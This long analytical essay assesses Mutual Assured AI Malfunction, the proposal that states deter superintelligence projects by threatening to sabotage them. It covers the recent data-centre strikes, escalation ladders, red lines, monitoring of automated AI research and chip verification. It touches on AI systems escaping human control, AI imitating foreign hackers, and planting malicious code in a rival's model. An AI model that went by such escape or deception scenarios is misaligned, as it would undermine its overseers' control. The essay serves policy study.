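Soliman argues that it did. Gulf governments still have money, cheap energy and a good location for serving users in South Asia and East Africa, and their leaders told him they would not slow down. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead.

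He wrote before the July attacks and before Amazon admitted that it could not restore several of its sites, and he relied partly on officials with an interest in sounding confident. Even in May, he found that some American technology companies were waiting to see what happened. In September, Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, more than a year after the announcement that it would take a fifth of the capacity.

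The missing lease is weak evidence that Iran's threats worked, because about nine months had already passed without one when the war began. The insurance problems are a clearer effect. The evidence suggests that the attacks made some companies more cautious without changing what Gulf governments wanted. Those governments can partly offset this caution because they supply much of the capital, which reduces the companies' risk. If the fighting stays paused, construction could speed up again, and Iran would have achieved little more than a delay.

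### How far the Gulf case applies to other AI projects

Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and the United States was already bombing Iran when the first drones struck Amazon's data centres. Attacking them therefore added little to the dangers Iran faced. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia, or an American strike on one in China, would start a war between nuclear powers. We can infer almost nothing from Iran's willingness to attack about whether China or the United States would launch such a strike.

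The sites also did different work from data centres used to train frontier AI models. When an Amazon data centre fails, a bank that uses it can often restore its records from a backup and rent computers elsewhere, but a company training its largest model may have no other cluster big enough. Losing that cluster for six months could matter far more than losing a cloud region, although the company could later resume training from copies of its model weights and code stored at another site.

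In a second example, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in early October, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres (Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). Russia is a nuclear power, so nuclear weapons do not always protect a country's data centres from attack. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival after more than four years of full-scale war, and a government at peace would have much more to lose from attacking a nuclear power.

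## The argument for mutual threats of sabotage, premise by premise

Iran and Ukraine attacked data centres during wars already under way. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on a threat to do something similar in peacetime, possibly against a nuclear power, to stop a particular kind of AI project. Its supporters hope the threat alone will be enough.

### What the proposal contains

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence endangers a state whether or not the rival can control the result, so the state has a reason to disable the project first. The rival can foresee this, which gives it a reason not to begin.

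*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers and that governments should work to maintain it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal blurs the description with the recommendation. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. The defender restated the description as a claim that frontier AI happens to need large, centralised computing that rival states can watch and cripple, and the recommendation as advice to keep projects vulnerable even if the technology changes, for example by agreeing to concentrate chips in a few places when smaller sites would do.

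The factual claim looks doubtful in late 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies are planning an intelligence recursion, and METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Fear of sabotage does not seem to be holding American developers back. A supporter could answer that no company is known to have started a recursion without human researchers, so nobody has tested the threat. The proposal's proponents wrote more cautiously in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that states "may soon enter" this kind of deterrence, which fits the evidence better.

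The threat is an *escalation ladder*, a series of increasingly severe responses. A state begins by spying on the rival's project. It can then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The ladder gives the rival chances to back down and, as MIRI notes, lets an attacker who is unsure how much force is necessary try milder measures first.

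Hendrycks and Khoja add several measures to make the threats less dangerous. Governments should say which of their security interests a rival's AI project would endanger, and keep discussing where the red lines are. They should avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, and agree on ways to check each other's conduct, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. The simplest version of the arrangement needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until states can move to one they can verify.

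### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM means disabling a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, although "prevention" is the more usual word when the rival may have no plan to strike. They argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war. When Rehman and colleagues described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. But a threat made in self-defence is still coercive, and the threatened state may not care about the motive.

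Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither superpower being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM uses a first strike as the means of enforcement. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation reliable and find that AI sabotage lacks, or may lack, most of them.

| Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable event | AI advances gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond |
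| Warning systems can see missiles coming | Developers may hide or disperse a project, and outsiders may misjudge its abilities |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether the means of response would survive an attack by advanced AI |
| Retaliation almost certainly causes devastation | The owner may rebuild or move training elsewhere |
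| Warheads do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet share an understanding of MAIM |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this comparison judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation, which MAIM does not use. They also point out that nuclear deterrence has worked even when some of its supposed conditions were shaky. Their answer deals well with two of the seven features, because a state that acts in advance does not need weapons that survive a first strike and may not need anyone to know who carried out the sabotage. It still has to recognise the project in time and do enough damage to matter. The danger that AI will escape control arguably helps their case by giving rivals another reason to intervene.

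In September 2025, the argument's proponents drew a comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has since become less encouraging, because more strikes followed in 2026 and inspectors no longer know where Iran's enriched uranium is.

### Delaney's three claims

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three claims. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China feels threatened:

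1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI projects to prevent it.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He defines losing nearly all its power as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. He considers the sabotage claim true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. He gives the three claims probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to about a 25% chance that events will follow this course.

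Delaney calls the claims "largely independent", but multiplying their probabilities doesn't require independence, only that each probability assumes the earlier claims are true, which is how he defines them. The harder problem is that changing one estimate should often change another. He notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. If someone puts the chance of Washington backing down at 40% instead of 60%, the product falls to about 17%. If that also lowers the chance of effective Chinese sabotage to 40%, the product falls to 11%.

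The 25% also leaves out the case in which deterrence works perfectly, which Delaney recognises is possible. If American leaders expect sabotage and never begin a recursion, China has nothing to attack, so no attack causes a six-month delay and the sabotage claim is false. On the other hand, if only the six-month delay matters, the third claim is unnecessary and the probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is an estimate of how likely China is to attack, do serious damage and then get the United States to give way.

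Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has no other way to compete. Americans have also considered stopping China. In *Superpowers and AGI*, the Washington think tank CNAS examines how either country might gain or lose power as AI reaches human level. It asks the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations or physical force could keep China from reaching that level first.

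### What Chinese officials and experts expect

Official Chinese statements about human-level AI tend to be more cautious than the American debate, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Thompson (2026) asked a dozen experts about the difference for *How China Thinks About AI*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that China's leaders care more about AI than about any other technology, but see it mainly as a way to improve many industries. Sheehan said Americans treat each advance as evidence about whether human-level AI is close.

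Some Chinese officials have doubted that today's methods will get that far. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, calling large models overhyped. It also cites a March 2023 survey in which most Chinese experts had negative views of large language models, but most of the progress that might have changed their minds came later. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the government now takes human-level AI seriously. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who calls such AI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu's company sells AI, which gives him a reason to say this, so his words are weak evidence of what the government thinks.

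Chinese developers are interested in AI that improves itself. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes their efforts to catch up with American companies. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but has the impression that Chinese companies believe in human-level AI more than in superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. A government advised by such researchers might not expect a sudden American breakthrough until it was too late to interfere.

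Chinese warnings about losing control of AI are easier to find. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers describe.

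In November, Qing Yuan (2026) warned in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that humans did not expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay may represent the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for a slowdown.

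Qing Yuan fears AI that nobody controls, which is a danger to every country. The essay criticizes export controls and countries that put their own security above that of others, but it does not mention sabotage or discuss the possibility that an America with superintelligence would dominate China. It recommends cooperation, starting with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and public health.

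This supports only part of Delaney's first claim. He counts a takeover by an uncontrolled American AI as one way China could lose its power, so a Chinese government that accepted Qing Yuan's warning would have reason to worry about American projects. But it would probably try to negotiate before it attacked, because the Americans would be in danger too. The public evidence that Beijing fears American domination through superintelligence is much weaker. Mazarr, writing before the Qiushi essay, found that Chinese experts generally did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

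Chinese leaders may say less in public than they believe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that major powers already follow their rivals' AI closely because they see it as an existential threat. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. They add that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on AI projects, and that cyber forces routinely prepare attacks on a rival's technology. That is probably true, but these forces prepare attacks as a matter of course, and only China's leaders could decide that American AI was dangerous enough to attack.

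### Would nuclear weapons still protect China?

China would have less to fear if its nuclear weapons could still deter a superintelligent rival. Delaney, like James Fearon, thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. An attack that disabled 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30 warheads.

Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and says that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept. But according to Sheehan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a superintelligent China could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States permanently subservient. If Chinese leaders think about American superintelligence the same way, Delaney's first claim is probably true.

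Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with superhuman scientists and engineers could keep developing new weapons faster than anyone could respond, so the danger does not depend on finding one weapon that defeats nuclear deterrence. This is a good reason to doubt that today's defences will last forever. However, the state would still have to build and deploy the weapons, and China could use that time to disperse its missiles or build more.

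Wildeford and Delaney also point out that China has usually been only months behind, which may be too short a gap for anyone to dominate. The defender who commented on their article agrees that the gap in capabilities is what matters, but argues that a recursion could make a lead of a few months very large. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its AI research becomes ten times faster, while China's continues at the old pace. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States will have made progress that would have taken almost six years at the old rate. The gap would be much smaller if China could copy the American systems during those months.

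### Would China attack?

Delaney describes attacks that China might consider, ranging from cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage and the killing of researchers to missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He thinks the more severe attacks are much less likely. He expects some kind of attack mainly because Chinese leaders would not trust the United States to leave their government in place. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as a threat to its core interests, and most governments will take large risks to survive.

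But an American superintelligence would not necessarily lead to an attempt to overthrow the Chinese government. Delaney distinguishes between being able to defeat any opponent and being able to do so while losing almost nothing. Even if victory were certain, a war might destroy some American cities or divert resources from an enormous economic boom. Chinese leaders who expected American leaders to reason this way would have less reason to strike first.

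Fear of retaliation is a stronger reason for restraint. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings by American generals as proof that a threat can work without a precise red line, since no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But this example also counts against them, because if China does not dare attack the grid, it may not dare attack American data centres either. It could choose sabotage too minor to provoke serious retaliation, but that is unlikely to cause a six-month delay.

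Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. They think rational states will escalate anyway if nobody sets up cooperative measures, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives them more chances to stop. This is a fair defence of having a ladder, but it does not establish whether China would escalate, since Chinese leaders might decide that American domination is only a possibility while retaliation is nearly certain.

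Custom may also hold China back. Governments treat training an AI model as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable in peacetime. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have already made such targets more familiar, though only in wartime. Delaney thinks strikes on American AI would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

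China might prefer to catch up rather than sabotage American projects. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese commentary from September, Zhou Li (2026) cites recent models by Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu as evidence that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. American estimates of a gap of up to nine months suggest that this is too optimistic, but China's choice depends on what its leaders believe. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on safety and security. Sabotaging the American projects would leave them with less work to build on.

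A state could also avoid falling too far behind by stealing its rival's model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. China would still be at a disadvantage because it has fewer advanced chips. If it had a fifth as many chips for running the same AI researcher, it could run only about a fifth as many copies. But that might be enough to prevent American dominance, and theft is much less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

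The defender of MAIM counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, since theft shrinks the rival's lead. This makes the theory easier to confirm but changes what it predicts. A state that loses its model to a spy can continue its project at full speed, and may even hurry. Theft could therefore prevent one country from dominating without reducing the risk that somebody loses control of an AI.

Better protection for American models could make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose a preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want American companies to reach the highest level of security, which aims to stop even the most capable states, though this policy would be hard to defend to Congress.

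### Can sabotage stop a project?

Experts who agree that China might attack still disagree about what an attack would achieve. MIRI expects only delay, and points out that a state that cannot guarantee the failure of a rival's project would have to threaten wider harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MAIM would then rely on punishment and carry a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects are currently easy to disrupt. They describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", and think defending the data centres, software and supply chains together would take so much time and effort that a company would lose ground to its competitors. Their argument is most convincing for the next few years, because companies are building many more data centres and improvements in AI may make software much easier to protect.

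Delaney mentions that sabotage could make a government distrust an AI model without destroying anything. If China planted malicious code in an American model, or merely claimed to have, American commanders might not trust the model with weapons or military planning. The company could continue its research, but the government would have trouble turning that research into military power. Creating such doubt could take little effort, though the company might be able to dispel it if it had good records of how it built the model.

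Mazarr objects that neither side can hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons. Whether this objection holds depends on how many of those targets an attacker has to hit. Suppose a project needs one year of computing. If it spreads the work evenly over 100 sites and loses ten, the remaining sites need about six extra weeks. If it uses only five large sites and loses four, the last one needs five years to do all the work. Hendrycks and Khoja have the second kind of project in mind, and they are probably right that sabotage would badly set back the largest training runs. But the threat of sabotage gives a project's owner a reason to spread the work over more sites.

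Timing could also defeat the threat. Mazarr argues that a state which reaches superintelligence before an attack arrives could use it to block the attack, and so have a "veto power" over its rival's threat. That would give the state a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to a similar worry by saying that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time. But the rival would still need to notice the recursion early.

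Rehman and colleagues object that stopping leaves a state as badly off as being sabotaged. This objection applies only if the rival demands an end to all advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a narrower threat that leaves the state free to use safer methods.

Suppose, for example, that a recursion is worth 100 to a state, while a slower project in which human researchers stay in charge is worth 50. Successful sabotage of either would wipe out the gain and leave the state with a loss of 10. Without any threat, the state chooses the recursion. But suppose its rival has a 60% chance of successfully sabotaging a recursion and only a 10% chance of ruining the slower project, perhaps by mistake. The expected value of the recursion is then 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10, or 34, and that of the slower project is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10, or 44. The state switches to the slower project, even though a 60% chance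 of sabotage is far below the 91% needed to stop the project through denial alone in the earlier example. The threat works only because the rival can tell the two projects apart most of the time, which may be very hard from the outside.

Much of the dispute comes from different ideas of what the threat is for. Hendrycks and Khoja regard slower and less risky development as a success, while MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI therefore sees this as a failure, but Hendrycks and Khoja could see it as a few more years to negotiate inspections. They have the better argument if governments would use the time well, but slowing both sides doesn't by itself make AI safer.

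If a state carries on regardless, Hendrycks and Khoja think its behaviour will at least reveal its aims. In their view, a government that rejects talks, hides its project and ignores several rounds of milder sabotage has confirmed that it is hostile, and its rivals can justify stronger action. This inference is risky because a government that only wanted to protect a commercial industry from foreign saboteurs might also refuse inspections and put its data centres behind thicker walls.

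### Would the United States back down?

Delaney puts the chance of an American retreat at 60%, largely on the view that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Both countries could survive as great powers if they slowed down together, which would satisfy most American aims. China might make a deal easier by accepting limits on its own AI. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own.

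American leaders could also refuse because giving way would look weak. Wildeford and Delaney think political opponents might call any settlement a surrender to blackmail, even one that served American interests. Washington could instead threaten massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its research progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would preserve the chance of an outright American victory.

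A president could reduce the embarrassment by giving other reasons for a slowdown, such as concern about safety. Jacquesthibs reports that after meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. China's official record of the meeting adds little detail, so the remark is weak evidence of what they agreed. But a government that already talks about joint guardrails could accept limits on research without admitting that threats had forced it to.

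Such a retreat would be easier after secret sabotage, since the public would not know that China had applied pressure, and much harder after an open attack that killed Americans. So the attacks most likely to convince Washington that China is serious are also the most likely to make concessions politically impossible.

### Should governments maintain the threat?

Even if mutual threats of sabotage could work, governments might be better off without them. Delaney compares three outcomes: the threats lead to nuclear war, they lead to a negotiated slowdown, or the United States races to superintelligence without interference. Whether the threats are worth making depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to keep control of superintelligence, and how a future shared with China compares with one that the United States dominates.

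Suppose an American official values a controlled superintelligence at 100 if the United States dominates and at 90 if it shares power with China. The official values a nuclear war at 10 and a loss of control at 0, and believes the chance of keeping control is 50% in a race and 80% after a slowdown. The race is then worth 50 and the slowdown 72. If threats of sabotage always lead to either a slowdown or a nuclear war, they are worth making when the chance of war is below about 35%.

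A more optimistic official might put the chance of keeping control of AI at 80% in a race and 90% after a slowdown. The race is then worth 80 and the slowdown 81, and the highest acceptable chance of war falls to about 1.4%. So two people can agree about China and about how bad nuclear war would be, but disagree about MAIM because one of them thinks AI is much easier to control.

The two officials would also want different policies. According to Delaney, the one who prefers MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from vital civilian and military facilities, so that an attack kills fewer people and is less likely to start a war. The one who prefers an American race should want protected data centres, training spread over many sites, and a credible threat of severe retaliation. A government that tried to do both would make its sites hard to sabotage while depending on its rival's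 ability to sabotage them.

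## Red lines and the problem of seeing them crossed

A threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project is useful only if the state making the threat can tell when such a project has begun. Three of the conditions on MIRI's checklist concern the red line. The rival must be unable to reach the feared outcome without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to detect a crossing in time, and both sides must understand where the line is.

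An invasion of Taiwan would meet all three conditions. China cannot conquer the island without attacking it, satellites would show the fleet assembling, and nobody would mistake the landing for anything else. The main candidates for a red line in AI are fully automated research, a dangerous capability shown in tests, and a ceiling on chips or computing power, but none of them is as clear as an invasion.

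### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a state needs to get from the red line to the feared outcome. In nuclear policy it usually means the time it takes to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and the 2015 deal with Iran was meant to keep it at about a year. A red line works only if breakout takes longer than the threatening state needs to notice the crossing, decide on a response and carry it out.

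Suppose an intelligence recursion would take six months to produce superintelligence. If a rival's spies need two months to notice it, its leaders need a month to agree on a response, and its saboteurs need another month to act, the rival has two months to spare. If the recursion takes only three months, the rival is a month too late.

Warning time can shrink before anyone crosses a red line. If superintelligence is 24 months away at the old pace of research, it is 12 months away at twice that pace and 2.4 months away at ten times that pace.

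### Fully automated research

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion. MIRI quotes Hendrycks's description of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", which he expects to take months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI objects that this is the latest point at which anyone could react. It adds that the same AI system might go from acceptable work, such as writing software, to building a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

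A state could also get close to superintelligence without crossing the line, because people still supervise the research. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage.

The other difficulty is what MIRI calls "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a progression. The company's staff first copied snippets of code from chatbots, then let AI agents edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The remaining step is for agents to build and train models themselves. Each change made commercial sense, and a rival that had tolerated one would have struggled to explain why the next one justified sabotage.

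### What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic has tried to measure this progression. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how the company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Its model Claude then analyzed how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

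By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but was fully autonomous in none of it. These figures come from a company's model grading its own contribution. A worried foreign official could still conclude from them that the company had come a quarter of the way to recursion in six months, though a calmer colleague could point out that no recursion had begun.

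METR had much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. From the main benchmark index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

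If a rival drew its red line at a doubling of the pace, METR's interval would span it. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

Well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic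 had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

Counting expectations makes sense for a company that wants early warning, but it would make a poor red line between states because a foreign government would have to find out what the company's managers believed. Doubling the pace of research also falls far short of a recursion, so two governments could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the danger had begun.

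### What a foreign intelligence service could conclude

Beijing could learn the main findings without espionage. IT之家 published the 26% figure on the day Anthropic released it, and METR's report is public. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's research had accelerated, that AI was probably the main cause, and that people were still in charge.

Predicting what happens next is harder. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company described this evidence as information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. The bottlenecks are especially important because they could determine whether research keeps speeding up or levels off.

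A company's public models show less of its progress than its unreleased ones do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

Financial data are ambiguous too. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company grew any faster than before.

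METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, so an intelligence service that watched data centres by satellite and counted chips would probably have missed it.

Stealing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain about how to combine it. A spy who obtained the full report would face the same uncertainty and would also have to consider whether someone had planted it. A careful intelligence service could probably say in late 2026 that Anthropic had not started a recursion, but not whether one was three months or three years away.

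### Dangerous capabilities shown in tests

A government could instead base its red line on what a model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists critical capabilities, including highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A threshold score on a test is easier to specify than the point at which AI assistance becomes automation.

MIRI explains why the line would still be hard to use. Models improve broadly, so one trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too, and a ban on the dangerous skill would cover much ordinary development. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, so they might cross the line by accident. Further training or better software tools might also push a finished model over the line months later.

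Outsiders can test a model once its owner releases it, as British and American government testers did with Kimi K3, but not while a company uses it only internally, as it would during a recursion. An owner that feared sabotage would also have a good reason to hide its test results or avoid testing. A capability line therefore works better between governments that have already agreed to share results than between rivals threatening each other.

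### The observability critique

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that poor visibility is the critical weakness of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state could see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. The state could also overlook a new model design and respond too late, or not at all.

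Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure to build than comparable American models. METR's finding about training compute has since strengthened this point.

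He also points out that intelligence services would have to watch many laboratories, with at least a dozen in the United States alone. Suppose a service checks twelve laboratories every month, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a recursion. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 95%. The service could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more real projects.

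Spying could itself raise tensions. Information that shows how close a country is to superintelligence would often also help its rivals catch up. An American company that found Chinese hackers reading its research plans could not tell whether they were checking whether a red line had been crossed or stealing the plans, and they might well be doing both.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these problems on the race to superintelligence, and governments would misjudge each other's projects even without the proposal. But a government that has promised to respond to a recursion may feel obliged to act on a doubtful report that it would otherwise have kept investigating. America's search for Iraqi weapons shows how much harm such a mistake can do.

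### The circularity objection

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone. MIRI considers this circular because the threat is credible only if the state making it can see the line being crossed, and it may need those same inspections to see that.

Breaking the circle depends on how much spies can find out without inspections. In the earlier example, where a recursion was worth 100 to a state and a slower project 50, the state chose the slower project once the chance of a rival successfully sabotaging a recursion exceeded about 51%. Suppose sabotage works 80% of the time once the rival knows about the recursion. If spies have a 50% chance of finding it in time, the overall chance of successful sabotage is 40%, and the threat fails. Inspections that raised the chance of detection to 80%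 would raise the overall chance to 64%, which is enough, but the threat is too weak to secure those inspections. If spies alone could find a recursion in time 65% of the time, the overall chance would be 52%, and the threat could start to work without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja have this second situation in mind when they say that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and later develop into international verification. They see lax security at most AI companies, which makes good spying plausible for now. But the evidence from Anthropic suggests that a spy could have access to a company's secrets without understanding them.

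Another option, which MIRI suggests, is to threaten other targets unless the rival admits inspectors. Refusing inspection would then be the red line, and a refusal is easy to see. But the rival would face punishment even though nobody had shown that it was doing anything dangerous. MIRI says such a demand seems unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

### Can an unclear line deter?

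Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line announced in advance. They favour some *strategic ambiguity*, deliberately leaving unclear what would trigger a response. The law is often similarly imprecise, using words such as "reasonable". They accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example.

Keeping a red line ambiguous can deter a rival from going right up to it. If a government announced that it would respond once AI led 50% of a rival's research, the rival could safely go to 49%. If the rival instead thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 70%, going to 49% carries a nearly even chance of provoking a response, so a cautious state would stop much earlier.

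Threats over automated research are only partly comparable to other ambiguous threats, because it may be unclear whether the act has happened. The United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, but everyone would know if China invaded. Generals may leave open which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, but a national blackout is hard to miss. In these cases the doubt is about the response or about how much damage would trigger it. Rival states also have no judge they both accept to settle what a vague term means, as a court can with "reasonable".

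If talks fail to make the line clear, Hendrycks and Khoja say the first steps up the escalation ladder can. A state might respond to a suspicious project with a mild disruption and explain why. This could work only if the rival knows who acted and what it should stop, which rules out secret sabotage. The disruption would also come after the rival had crossed the line, so complying would mean giving up something it already has.

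Even if a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, rivals may have little time. METR's team needed eleven weeks to assess one cooperative company. If a foreign intelligence service took as long to assess a six-month recursion, its government would have about three and a half months left to decide and act. Without the company's help, the service would probably take longer. If the acceleration keeps compounding, as Cotra's simplest extrapolation assumes, superintelligence would arrive within a year after November 2026, though she presents this as a naive projection.

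### Verification measures and how ready they are

Better information would help with most of these problems. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described work on checking where chips are and on using AI to help inspect data centres as "early yet promising".

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. These checks could reveal that chips sold to Singapore had moved to China, or that a large number had gathered at an undeclared site. They could not show what the chips were doing. They would also miss chips that lack the means to answer, and each government would want assurance that the other had not left some chips out of the scheme.

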